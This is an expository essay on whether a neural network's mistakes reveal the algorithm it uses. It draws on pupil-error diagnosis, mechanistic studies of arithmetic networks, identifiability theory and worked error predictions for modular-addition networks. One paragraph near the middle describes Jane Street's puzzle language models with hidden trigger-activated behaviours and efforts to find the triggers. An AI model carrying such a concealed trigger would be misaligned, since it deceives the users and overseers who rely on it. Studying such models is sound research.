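# Testing whether a network's errors reveal its algorithm, using networks already reverse-engineered

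## What error-based diagnosis is, and why known networks can test it

Error-based diagnosis means inferring the procedure a system follows from its mistakes, using both which inputs it gets wrong and which wrong answers it gives. Teachers do this with pupils, and researchers do it with neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from numerical weights adjusted during training rather than from instructions a person wrote. Nobody knows the true procedure of most networks, so nobody can check whether a diagnosis is right. But researchers have worked out the algorithms of a few small networks by examining their internals, and these networks can be used to test error-based diagnosis.

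### A pupil with one faulty rule

A pupil writes 63 − 29 = 46 instead of 34. Ben-Zeev gives this sum as an example of the "smaller-from-larger" mistake, in which the pupil never borrows but subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. Here the units give 9 − 3 = 6 and the tens give 6 − 2 = 4. The same rule also explains the pupil's correct answers, such as 68 − 25 = 43, where no column needs a borrow. A teacher who has spotted the rule can predict that the pupil will write 45 for 52 − 17.

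John Seely Brown and Richard Burton turned this into a method in work published in 1978. A year earlier, in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977) had broken subtraction into subskills, such as borrowing or recalling that 9 − 3 is 6, and stored faulty versions, which they called "bugs", beside the correct ones. To diagnose a pupil, a program switched bugs in, singly or in combination, ran the altered procedure on the pupil's own problems, and kept whatever reproduced the pupil's answers. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) held diagnosis to a strict standard. Saying that a pupil had a bug meant predicting which problems the pupil would get wrong and the exact digits of the wrong answers, and they credited a bug only when it generated the answers to an entire test. They attributed other errors to slips, where a pupil does something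 unintended.

Even with this standard, the inference can be wrong. Brown and colleagues describe a pupil, Max, who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column and has never borrowed. He answers 253 to 437 − 284, and his teacher wrongly concludes that he borrowed and then forgot to take 1 from the hundreds column. Both accounts yield 253 because the tens digits differ by 5, so 13 − 8 equals 8 − 3. The earlier sum, 63 − 29, would have distinguished them, because smaller-from-larger gives 46 and the forgotten decrement gives 44.

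Some pairs of bugs give the same answer to every sum. One pupil adds each column without carrying and writes the number of carries at the front of the answer. Another writes each carry to the left of the next digit instead of adding it in. Both write 38 + 46 = 174, and according to Brown and colleagues their answers always match. Many pupils also fit no catalogued bug. According to *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, programs that diagnosed subtraction errors from answers alone failed on about half of the children they analysed.

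### Why researchers read the errors of networks

A network's outputs are easy to collect and its internals are hard to read, so its errors are a tempting source of evidence about its algorithm. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compares image-recognition networks with human observers, argues that two systems may score equally well using quite different strategies. Evidence of a shared strategy requires that they make errors on the same inputs more often than chance would produce given their scores.

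In arithmetic, researchers most often use errors to try to determine whether a network has one general procedure, such as column addition, or a *bag of heuristics*, meaning many narrow rules that together give mostly correct answers. A general procedure with one broken step should fail only on inputs that need that step, whereas a bag of heuristics should fail in patches, wherever its rules give the right answer too little support.

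Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a bag of this kind in four language models by examining their internals. In Llama3-8B, for example, one neuron (a single unit of the network) becomes active on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each raise the score of 158 a little. The heuristics were only weakly linked to the model's mistakes. The researchers compared 50 prompts that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong, expecting that the wrong ones might match too few heuristics, but the wrong ones matched more on average. The neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was lower on the failures, but only slightly. If the mistakes are this hard to explain even when the heuristics are known, a person who saw only the mistakes would have had little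 evidence from which to infer the heuristics.

A third explanation is that the network follows a sound procedure but carries it out noisily. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) dispute earlier readings of language-model failures as a collapse of reasoning or an inability to compose simple functions. (Transformers are the network design behind today's language models.) In their account, small inaccuracies in how the model picks out relevant earlier text add up as the task gets longer, and the answer is wrong once the total passes a threshold. Accuracy on a task of length *c* is then the probability that a chi-squared variable with *q* degrees of freedom stays below *q*/(*rc*²), where *r* measures the noise per token (a unit of text) and *q* is the number of directions in which the answer can plausibly go wrong.

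By fitting only *r* and *q*, Raju and Netrapalli matched the accuracy of three models on most of eight tasks. One task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Accuracy on it collapsed as the number of moves grew, even when the prompt included the solving algorithm. The curve did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on plain addition at all, but it did fit once the prompt imposed a fixed method. From this they infer that the model may choose different algorithms for numbers of different lengths. This inference is also an error-based diagnosis, and they did not check it against the model's internals.

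### Trying the method where the answer is known

Disputes like this one are hard to settle when the true procedure is unknown. To get around this, researchers can apply the method to a system whose procedure is already known and compare the diagnosis with that procedure. Brown and colleagues tested human diagnosers this way with a computer game, BUGGY, in which the program played a pupil with a planted bug. The player made up problems, saw the simulated pupil's answers, proposed a bug, and passed only by reproducing the pupil's answers to five new problems.

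Twenty-four student teachers took a paper test before and after about an hour and a half of play. The test had seven sets of wrong answers that each followed a single rule and three that followed none. The student teachers fully explained 55 of the 168 rule-governed sets before playing and 75 after. They also proposed rules for 19 of the 72 patternless sets before playing and 24 after, so practice did not stop them from seeing rules where there were none. One player saw 19 + 9 = 199 and guessed that the pupil writes the bottom number after the top one. The player then tried only problems with a single digit at the bottom, and every answer fit the guess. The pupil was actually putting the single-digit number last wherever it stood, as 8 + 12 = 128 showed.

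A network with a known algorithm can stand in for BUGGY's pupil, and some of the possible tests are much harder than others.

*Forward prediction* starts from the known algorithm and predicts which inputs will fail and how. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) provide a clear example in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*. They had AI agents write a network's weights directly in code, with no training. To find greatest common divisors of numbers up to three digits, one agent used the subtractive form of Euclid's algorithm, which replaces the pair (*A*, *B*) with (|*A* − *B*|, min(*A*, *B*)) until it becomes (*g*, 0), where *g* is the greatest common divisor. The network has 1,000 copies of the block that performs this step, and the pair 999 and 1 needs all of them. We can therefore predict, without running the network, that the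 pair 5,000 and 1 would come out as 4,000 and 1, still unfinished, if the network could accept it.

*Discrimination* uses errors to choose between candidate algorithms listed in advance. The bug-hunting programs did this by explaining a pupil's errors as combinations of what a later chapter by Brown and VanLehn called "prespecified, primitive bugs". Networks also need discrimination because training does not always lead to the same algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) showed that training networks on modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock face, can produce several.

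*Blind recovery* means working out the algorithm from errors alone, with no list of candidates. *Automatic Diagnosis of Students' Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics* (Feldman, Cho and colleagues, 2018) came close to this with schoolchildren. Its system used a pupil's answers to work out how the pupil was wrongly combining basic skills, without a hand-made catalogue of bugs. It replicated 86% of the answers that contained clear systematic mistakes, and 53% matched a known misconception exactly. The system still needed the basic skills as building blocks, and nobody knows what the equivalent building blocks are in an unfamiliar network.

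Success at forward prediction is little evidence that a diagnosis will pass the harder tests. The smaller-from-larger rule and the teacher's wrong diagnosis both correctly predict Max's 253. Similarly, several algorithms may account equally well for every error a network makes. Published work on reverse-engineered networks often doesn't test even forward prediction. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the common checks compare the whole network's scores or outputs with those of the components thought to do the task, without separately testing whether those components reproduce the network's mistakes.

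### How an algorithm comes to be known

For most tasks, researchers don't know which algorithm to look for, because people usually train a network when they have no algorithm for the task. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) names simple mathematical tasks as the exception. Even for those tasks, researchers have to determine which algorithm a particular network uses, mainly by intervening on its internals.

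A network gives each possible answer a score, called a *logit*, and outputs the answer with the highest score. *Ablation* removes a component, or replaces its activity with something uninformative, and measures how the scores change. The choice of replacement matters. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the component's average activity over many inputs, its activity on one contrasting input, and a constant tuned for the purpose. *Activation patching* copies activity from one run into another. Nikankin and colleagues ran a model on 226 − 68, swapped in one component's activity from a run on 21 + 17, and measured how far the probability of 158 fell and that of 38 rose. Components with large effects make up the *circuit*, the subset of the network that carries out the task. To check the circuit, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the activity of everything outside it with averages, and the circuit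 preserved 96% of the model's performance. They used only prompts that the model answered correctly, so the 96% doesn't show whether the circuit also accounts for the model's mistakes.

Being able to read an intermediate quantity, such as a remainder, off a network's activity is weaker evidence than these interventions provide, because it doesn't show that the network computes with that quantity. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) studied a transformer that extracts digits of numbers in different bases. The quantities of the textbook method were readable from the network's activity, but causal tests showed that they were not the main information it passed along to produce its answer.

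Researchers can be certain which algorithm a network uses if they build the network themselves. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. Its sorting program counts, for each number, how many numbers in the list are no larger, then moves the number to that position. The program fails on repeated numbers because it gives both copies the same position. However, *InterpBench* (2024) points out that most weights in a compiled network are zero and the rest look little like those of a trained network. It instead trains networks to follow a known circuit, which yields more natural weights.

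Most algorithms that researchers call known lie between these extremes. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained 46 small transformers and found the same set of component roles in all 27 accurate networks that handle addition. They ran their most thorough causal tests on four. In one network that adds five-digit numbers, they kept 48 of 152 components and replaced the others with averages. The network retained 94% of its accuracy, while a random set of 48 components retained none. When they used activity from other inputs instead of averages, the network retained 62%. In the same test on subtraction, networks that do both operations sometimes retained as little as 19% of their accuracy when only the mapped components were kept. An algorithm can therefore be well established for one operation and only partly established for another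 in the same network. When its predictions about errors fail, the diagnosis may be wrong or the algorithm may be incomplete.

### Where the errors come from

The networks that researchers understand best rarely make mistakes. Quirke and colleagues added more of the problems that their early models got wrong to the training data, after which most of the models made fewer than ten mistakes in a million. Zhang and colleagues needed errors for their study, so they dropped an addition task on which the model made only seven errors in the test set. Researchers who want to study mistakes therefore usually test networks early in training, give them unusual inputs, damage them deliberately, or use networks that are too small for the task.

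A model's errors early in training can be quite different from its errors on unusual inputs, even in one experiment. In *Nothing from Something* (2026), researchers trained a model on arithmetic while withholding one digit. On ordinary problems, its early mistakes were near misses that faded with training, but its mistakes involving the missing digit remained. Someone who looked only at the early errors would conclude that the model had a rough sense of size, while someone who looked only at the final errors would conclude that its vocabulary had a gap.

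An ablated network is missing a part that the intact one uses, so its errors may reflect what the remaining parts do without their usual input. An undersized network may never have learned the full algorithm. The one-layer adder that preceded Quirke and colleagues' models handled single carries but failed when a carry had to pass through several columns in a row. Those errors are a fair guide to the small network, but the larger models solve the same problems by a procedure that the small one lacks.

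Researchers can also use the *margin* instead of errors. It is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit among the wrong answers. A negative margin means the network made an error, and a small positive margin means it came close to one. Researchers can therefore rank inputs by how close the network came to failing, even if it never errs. Computing the margin requires access to the logits, and the teacher marking Max's subtraction had no such scores.

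## What a network's outputs can settle in principle

Recording a network's output for every possible input would show which function it computes, including every error it makes. Many algorithms compute the same function, so the record would not determine which one the network uses. In practice, people can usually test only some of the inputs, and the network may behave differently on the rest.

### Machines that no experiment can tell apart

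Edward Moore proved results about both problems in 1956. He studied machines with a finite number of internal states, which read one symbol at a time, change state and emit an output. An experimenter chooses the inputs and watches the outputs but cannot open the machine. Moore showed that no finite experiment can identify a completely unknown machine of this kind, because some other machine would give the same outputs throughout the experiment and behave differently later. For example, suppose a machine works like a combination lock and outputs 0 until it receives one particular sequence of 50 digits. Until someone enters that sequence, its outputs are the same as those of a machine that always outputs 0.

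Experimenters can get around this if they know beforehand a limit on the number of states, and the machine can get from any state to any other. A long enough experiment then identifies the machine, except that it can't distinguish between machines with identical behaviour. For example, suppose two machines read a string of bits and report whether the number of 1s so far is odd. One has two states, "even" and "odd". The other counts the 1s in a cycle of four and reports "odd" at one and three. They agree on every string, so nobody can tell from the outputs which of them is running.

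Moore's method requires an experiment whose length grows so fast with the number of states that the method is useless for most networks. But some small networks, such as those that add numbers on a small clock face, have so few possible inputs that researchers can test all of them. They then know exactly which function the network computes and are unsure only of the procedure it uses.

### Trading a representation against the process that reads it

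Psychologists faced the same difficulty in the 1970s, when they disagreed about whether people store mental images as pictures or as sets of abstract statements. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour alone could not settle the question. An experiment can only test a representation together with the processes that create, change and read it, so two theories with different representations can predict the same behaviour if their processes differ in a way that compensates.

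In Anderson's proof, one theory encodes a stimulus, transforms the encoding and decodes the result into a response, and a one-to-one translation connects its representations with those of a rival theory. The rival can then encode as the first theory does and translate the result. To transform an encoding, it translates back, applies the first theory's transformation and translates forward. To respond, it translates back and decodes. Each translation back undoes the one before it, so the rival gives the same response to every stimulus. Its steps also match the first theory's one for one, so if they run at the right speeds, it reproduces the reaction times too.

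A theory that mimics another's predictions can be quite natural. People who judge whether a tilted letter is normal or mirror-reversed take longer the further it is tilted. In a picture theory, the mind holds the letter as a grid of filled and empty cells and rotates the grid in small steps. In a theory that mimics it, the mind holds a list of line segments and an angle, and changes the angle in small steps. Both theories predict times that rise with the tilt, and Anderson thought the second was, if anything, more plausible.

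In *Distinguishing theories of representation*, Hayes-Roth (1978) objected to the premise that an invertible translation connects the states of the two theories. The proof fails without that premise. If one representation discards information that the other keeps, no process can recover it, and the theories will differ on any task that needs it.

Pylyshyn (1979), in *The rate of "mental rotation" of images*, accepted that a theorist can always adjust the process to fit, but argued that doing so makes the theory less general. A mechanism invented to explain one result also has to explain others. Pylyshyn then tested the version of the picture theory in which the mind rotates a whole image at once. If that version is right, the speed of rotation should not depend on what the person does with the image afterwards. Participants judged whether a tilted shape was part of another figure. The extra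 time per degree of tilt varied with practice, with the figure and with the kind of comparison, and it was lower when the shape was a natural part of the figure. Pylyshyn concluded that people work through the figure piece by piece. This is evidence against one pairing of representation and process. Experiments can refute a particular pairing, as Anderson agreed, but they cannot show that the surviving one is the only one that fits.

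Anderson also listed physiology, parsimony and efficiency as evidence that might go beyond behaviour. To match reaction times, the mimic has to do its extra translating in the same time, so Anderson had to assume that it works faster. Limits on speed and size would therefore exclude some mimics, but psychologists didn't know the brain's limits. Researchers do know how many layers and units a neural network has, and they can record all of its internal activity. Response times are little help, though, because a standard network performs the same operations on every input of a given length.

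### Errors that carry no information

A mistake can reveal a step that a correct answer does not, but it is easy to construct two procedures that make many errors and still cannot be told apart by their outputs.

A system can find the parity of *n* bits (whether the number of 1s is odd) using XOR steps, each of which returns 1 if its two input bits differ and 0 if they match. A chain combines the first two bits, then combines the result with the third bit, and so on. A tree combines the bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one bit is left. Both take *n* − 1 steps. Suppose each step independently returns the wrong bit with probability *e*.

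When one input to an XOR step flips, its output flips too, so a wrong bit passes through all the later steps. The final answer is therefore wrong exactly when an odd number of steps went wrong, however they are arranged. The probability of that is

(1 − (1 − 2*e*)^(*n*−1)) / 2.

For 16 bits and *e* = 0.01, 0.98 to the power 15 is about 0.74, so both systems are wrong about 13% of the time. The rate is the same on every input, so looking at which inputs fail doesn't help tell the systems apart. The wrong answers don't help either, because each input has only one possible wrong answer. A million errors would give a very precise estimate of *e* but no evidence about whether the system was a chain or a tree.

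Intermediate results would distinguish the chain from the tree. Suppose each system outputs the result of all 15 steps, and the only 1 in the input is the ninth bit. The chain outputs seven 0s, for the parities of the first two through the first eight bits, and then eight 1s. The tree outputs only four 1s, from the four steps whose block of bits includes the ninth. With *e* = 0.01, all 15 steps are correct on 86% of trials, so a few trials are enough to tell the two apart.

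The number of layers might also help tell the chain from the tree. If each layer could do only one round of pairwise XORs, the chain would need 15 layers and the tree four, so a six-layer network could not be using the chain. But this depends on knowing what a layer can do. One layer can add up all the bits and the next can check whether the total is odd, a method that is neither a chain nor a tree.

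### How much evidence each trial provides

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, give a general way to calculate whether an experiment can establish a claim about how a system works. They consider every rival mechanism for which the claim is false and ask how much evidence the experiment provides against the rival that is hardest to exclude. They call this quantity the information distance, D*:

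D* = max over *w* of the minimum over rivals of Σₐ *w*ₐ · KL(*P*ₐ ‖ *P*′ₐ).

Here *a* is an action the experimenter can take, such as presenting a certain input, and *w*ₐ is the fraction of trials spent on it. *P*ₐ is the probability distribution of the results under the true mechanism, and *P*′ₐ is the distribution under the rival. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the average evidence that one trial provides for the true mechanism over the rival. The experimenter divides the trials to maximize the evidence against the rival that is hardest to rule out.

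If D* is positive, a test that wrongly asserts the claim with probability at most α needs, on average, at least ln(1/α)/D* trials. For α = 0.05 that is about 3/D*. If D* is zero, a test that asserts the claim at most 5% of the time when it is false will also assert it at most 5% of the time when it is true, no matter how many trials it uses. D* is zero for the chain and the tree because both give the right answer with the same probability on every input, which makes every KL term zero.

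He and colleagues built a pair of networks with the same property. One is a loop of four noisy units, each of which computes the parity of the other three. The other is a line in which each unit copies the one before it. The experimenter sets the first unit and reads an output unit two updates later. In both networks, the output fails to match the input 42% of the time, whatever the starting state, so the errors are frequent but don't show which network produced them. The arithmetic is the same as for the chain and the tree. Each unit has a fidelity of 1 − 2*e* for error rate *e*, and the fidelities multiply between input and output. The product is 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 = 0.155 in the loop and 0.394 × 0.394 = 0.155 in the line.

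Reading a single unit inside the network gives expected odds of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17 trials, even with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time. Reading all four units gives those odds after about four trials. Changing the delay also distinguishes the two networks, because they behave differently one or three updates after the input. But He and colleagues prove that for any chosen delay, every looped network of this kind has a loop-free twin that behaves the same at that delay, so an experimenter restricted to one delay cannot rule out the twin.

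They also trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry information forward in hidden units (six in this case). The task was to report the parity so far after each bit of a six-bit sequence, and all 30 networks reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then used activation patching, copying the activity of some hidden units from a run on one opening sequence into a run on another. If the network then answered as though it had read the first opening, those units carried the parity. The smallest set that worked more than 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three units in nineteen networks and four units in one network.

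This shows that accuracy doesn't determine the circuit. The result is weaker than the one about the loop and the line, because two networks that are always right can still have different logits, which might be enough to tell them apart. The number of units also depends on the 90% threshold. And a network that stores the parity in four units may follow the same procedure as one that stores it in two, whereas the modular-addition networks in *The Clock and the Pizza* can follow different procedures.

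### When errors narrow the field

The chain and the tree are indistinguishable because every step fails equally often, whatever its inputs. Without that assumption, errors can tell them apart. For example, suppose a step that should return 1 returns 0 with probability 0.01, and steps never fail otherwise. When a 16-bit input contains a single 1, the answer is wrong if any step between that 1 and the answer fails. The tree always has four such steps, so its error rate is 3.9% wherever the 1 is. The chain's error rate varies with position, from 14% when the 1 is first and passes through 15 steps to 1% when it is last and passes through only one.

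However, this depends on all steps failing at the same rate. A tree could copy the chain's error rates on all these inputs if its first-round steps failed at different rates, depending on which bit was the 1, and its later steps never failed. That tree needs a separate failure rate for almost every position, whereas the chain needs only one. It also stops matching the chain on new inputs. With 1s in first and third place, the tree would be wrong about 23% of the time and the chain about 0.9%. This is the loss of generality that Pylyshyn described. Someone could adjust the tree again to fit the new result, but each adjustment makes it a less believable explanation.

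Most trained networks always give the same answer to the same input, so their errors are part of the function they compute. Correct answers do little to distinguish candidate procedures, because every correct procedure gives them, but errors can help more because procedures that agree when they work may fail differently. A single error can eliminate every candidate that would have answered differently on that input. However, errors cannot distinguish two candidates that would make the same ones, and they cannot rule out that a procedure nobody has thought of would also make them.

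### Networks that hide what they do

An observer who sees only a network's outputs can sometimes learn almost nothing about its algorithm. In 2025, the trading firm Jane Street published a network as a puzzle, along with all of its weights. The network outputs 0 for almost every input, including the example that came with it, "vegetable dog".

Alex, a university student who solved the puzzle, noticed that the weights were all whole numbers, which meant someone had designed the network by hand. The last two layers compared a 16-byte number computed by the earlier layers with a number stored in the network, and the output was 1 only if they matched. Alex first tried using a solver program to work backwards to an input that would make them match. Merging redundant parts of the network cut the problem from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish.

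The layer widths repeated 32 times, which suggested a hash function, a procedure that scrambles text into a number of fixed length and is very hard to reverse. Alex entered some text, computed several common hashes of it separately, and compared them with the activity in the second-to-last layer. The MD5 hash matched, so the stored number was the MD5 hash of the secret input. Jane Street had hinted that this input was two English words, and Alex found it by hashing pairs of words until one hash matched the stored number.

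A random input has about a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of producing a 1, so random testing would never have found the secret input. Someone who guessed that it was two English words could have found it without the weights by trying pairs on the network. But this would have revealed only one special input and nothing about MD5, because a network that compared its input with a stored phrase would give the same answers on any input anyone is likely to try.

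The network also makes a mistake that does not show in its outputs. For inputs longer than 32 characters, it encodes the length wrongly and so computes the wrong hash. It still outputs 0, as it almost certainly would with the correct hash. Alex found the bug by comparing the network's internal values with those of a correct MD5 program, and Jane Street replied that it was unintentional.

In 2026, Jane Street ran a contest with a warm-up language model and three main ones, each with a hidden behaviour that only certain inputs would trigger. According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people solved the warm-up, which responded to the first 15 digits of pi with the golden ratio. Its trigger was broader than Jane Street had intended, and a general mention of pi often set it off. Three people found the full trigger and behaviour of one main model, but nobody did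 so for the other two.

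## The errors that the known modular-addition algorithm predicts

Researchers can predict a network's errors from its algorithm only if they know the algorithm precisely enough to calculate with it, as they do for modular addition. In modular addition, sums wrap around at a number called the modulus, *p*. With *p* = 59, for example, 23 + 50 = 73 becomes 14.

### Adding angles on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on addition modulo 113 and worked out how they do it. The networks place the numbers around circles and add their angles. On a circle of frequency *k*, which has *p* evenly spaced places, consecutive numbers sit *k* places apart, so the number *a* has the angle 2π*ka*/*p*. The network represents *a* by the cosine and sine of this angle, and combines the two inputs using the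 identities

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*.

This gives the position of *a* + *b* on the circle. The network then scores each possible answer *c* by how close it lies to that position. The score is cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*), which is 1 for the correct answer and lower for the others. Some wrong answers lie right beside the correct one and score almost as high, so the network adds up the scores from several circles:

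Clock logit of *c* = Σₖ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*).

The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in its logits. Removing any one of these frequencies from the logits made the network much worse, while removing everything else improved it. Four networks trained from other random starting weights used the same method, each with a different set of three or four frequencies.

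*The Clock and the Pizza* named this algorithm the Clock and described a second one, the Pizza, which averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint of two points at angles *x* and *y* lies in the direction (*x* + *y*)/2, or directly opposite, at a distance of |cos((*x* − *y*)/2)| from the centre. The network doubles the direction, which gives *x* + *y* in either case, but the distance from the centre remains as a multiplier:

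Pizza logit of *c* = Σₖ |cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)| · cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*).

The Clock logit depends only on how far *c* is from the correct answer, while the Pizza logit also depends on the difference between the inputs.

### Which wrong answers come closest

One network in *The Clock and the Pizza* adds modulo 59 using circles of frequency 17, 3 and 44. It is a Pizza network, but we first put these frequencies into the Clock formula, which is simpler.

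On the circle of frequency 17, answers that differ by 7 are neighbours, because 17 × 7 = 119, one more than 2 × 59. Neighbours differ by 20 on the circle of frequency 3, because 3 × 20 = 60, one more than 59, and by 4 on the circle of frequency 44, because 44 × 4 = 176, one less than 3 × 59. A network with only one of these circles would give the correct answer a score of 1 and its neighbours a score of cos(2π/59) ≈ 0.994.

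With all three circles weighted equally, the correct answer scores 3. The table shows the scores of some wrong answers, rounded to two decimal places.

| Distance from the correct answer | Frequency 17 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 44 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±20 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 1.94 |
| ±4 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 1.86 |
| ±24 | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 1.85 |
| ±21 | 0.95 | 0.91 | −0.53 | 1.33 |
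| ±3 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 1.31 |
| ±1 | −0.24 | 0.95 | −0.03 | 0.69 |
| ±7 | 0.99 | −0.62 | 0.19 | 0.56 |

For 5 + 7 = 12, the closest wrong answers are 32 and 51, then 8 and 16, then 36 and 47. The adjacent numbers 11 and 13 are only the eighth-closest pair. The answers 5 and 19, which differ from 12 by 7, are next to it on the first circle but far from it on the second.

The Clock formula scores the correct answer 1.06 above the highest-scoring wrong answer on every input, so it never makes a mistake. A real network that follows the formula can still make mistakes because its weights are imperfect or someone has disturbed it. If the disturbance is small and affects all answers about equally, most wrong answers should be off by 20, 4 or 24. The formula doesn't predict that any inputs will fail more often than others.

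Which wrong answers are likely depends on the network's frequencies. In the network that adds modulo 113, the circle of frequency 14 gives answers that are off by 8 a score of 0.998, but the circle of frequency 35 gives them −0.990, so their overall score is not close to that of the correct answer. Two networks that use the same algorithm can therefore have quite different lists of likely wrong answers.

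### Which inputs a Pizza network is likeliest to get wrong

The multiplier in the Pizza formula is close to zero when the two inputs lie almost opposite each other on a circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre. Since 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but inputs 29 places apart have a multiplier of only 0.027. Inputs are 29 places apart on the circle of frequency 17 when they differ by 26, on the circle of frequency 3 when they differ by 10, and on the circle of frequency 44 when they differ by 2.

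For those inputs, one circle contributes almost nothing, so separating the correct answer from the wrong answers depends on the other two. Consider 30 + 32, which is 3 modulo 59. The multipliers are 0.24, 0.95 and 0.03, so the correct answer scores 1.21 instead of 3. The answers 24 and 41, which are off by 21, score 1.08, leaving a margin of 0.14. The margin is much larger for the sums on either side, at 0.67 for 30 + 31 and 0.94 for 30 + 33.

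Inputs that differ by 26 have the smallest margin, 0.07, and their highest-scoring wrong answers are off by 20. Inputs that differ by 10 have the third smallest, 0.16, and their highest-scoring wrong answers are off by 7. The Pizza formula still gives the right answer every time, but a disturbance too small to affect most sums could change the answers to these. The three differences cover 354 of the 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs of inputs, or about 10%. *The Clock and the Pizza* reports that errors are more likely on pairs that lie almost opposite each other.

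### How these errors would look without the formula

A slightly disturbed Pizza network would fail on 30 + 32 but not on 30 + 31 or 30 + 33. It would often fail when the inputs differed by 2, 10 or 26, numbers that would seem unrelated to someone who didn't know about the circles. The wrong answers would be off by 21, 7 or 20, depending on the difference between the inputs, and rarely by 1.

Every one of these errors comes from a single short formula with three numbers in it. Someone who didn't know the formula might conclude that the network has no general procedure, because errors this large and irregular look more like the result of a bag of heuristics in which a few rules are missing or wrong. A person adding carelessly tends to be off by a little, or by 10 if they forget a carry, and a network that tracked size only roughly would also make near misses.

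The observer could also easily miss the pattern in the inputs. Every number from 0 to 58 appears as the first input in exactly six weak pairs, so counting errors by either input alone would not reveal it. The pattern appears only when the errors are sorted by the difference between the inputs. On a grid of all the sums, the weak pairs form diagonal stripes, whereas a bag of heuristics might fail in patches.

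### Finding the frequencies from the errors

An observer who suspected that the network used circles could look for the frequencies with a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly data repeats at each frequency. Let *d* be the wrong answer minus the correct one. For each frequency *k* from 1 to 29, the observer would average cos(2π*kd*/59) over all the errors. An average near 1 means the wrong answers lie close to the correct ones on that circle, and an average near 0 means the circle is probably irrelevant. Frequencies above 29 add nothing, because the circles for *k* and 59 − *k* (such as 15 and 44) are mirror images and give the same cosines.

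Whether this works depends on how the errors arise. Suppose the Clock network with frequencies 17, 3 and 44 samples each answer with probability proportional to e raised to its logit. It is then wrong about 83% of the time, and its errors are spread over all answers. The averages are about 0.35 for frequencies 3, 15 and 17 and at most about 0.1 for every other frequency, so the observer would find all three circles.

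Suppose there is so little noise that the only errors are the wrong answers scoring closest to the correct one, spread equally over ±20, ±4 and ±24. Frequency 15, which the network uses, has the highest average, at 0.89. Frequencies 12 and 27 come next at 0.68, then 29 at 0.58, but the network uses none of these. The real frequencies 17 and 3 follow at 0.51 and 0.49. The false frequencies are combinations of the real ones: 12 is 15 − 3, 27 is 59 − (15 + 17), and 29 is 59 − 2 × 15. They appear because the number of errors is not proportional to the score. A small difference in score determines whether a wrong answer occurs often or never, and this nonlinearity produces sums and differences of the real frequencies.

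An observer who took the three highest averages would therefore get one frequency right and two wrong. It would be better to try every set of three frequencies, since there are only 3,654, and keep the sets that best predict the observed errors. For a Pizza network, the observer could also use the error rate at each difference between the inputs, because the multipliers repeat at the same frequencies. But these methods are discrimination rather than blind recovery, because the observer must already know the formula and uses the errors only to fill in its numbers.

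Logits make the task much easier, and they can be analyzed even if the network never makes a mistake. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to the logits for all 113 × 113 inputs and found only 20 large components, all belonging to the five frequencies.

An observer also needs the right transform. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studied networks that multiply modulo a prime. Earlier researchers had applied the ordinary Fourier transform to such networks and found that all frequencies seemed to matter, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. The spectrum became sparse once the transform was adapted to multiplication. The network represents each number as a power of a fixed base and adds the exponents. For instance, modulo 59, 8 × 16 is 2³ × 2⁴ = 2⁷, which is 10. If the exponents lie around circles, the likely wrong answers will be the right answer multiplied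 by certain powers of 2. An observer would then have to study the ratio of the wrong answer to the right one, because the differences would look random.

### How margins grow with the number of frequencies

Each extra circle tends to separate the correct answer from rivals that the other circles place beside it. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, estimated how many circles a network needs. They modelled the logits as an equally weighted sum of *m* cosines, as in the Clock formula, with frequencies chosen at random. Their theorem says that, with probability at least ρ, the correct answer beats every rival by more than δ*m* if

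*m* > (2 ln *p* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

Here δ is the required margin as a share of the correct answer's score, *m*. If δ is about 0.156 and ρ is one half, the condition simplifies to *m* > ln *p*. This requires at least five frequencies for both *p* = 59 and *p* = 113. Nanda and colleagues found five in their main network, which used *p* = 113. For a 95% chance at *p* = 59, the theorem requires at least seven.

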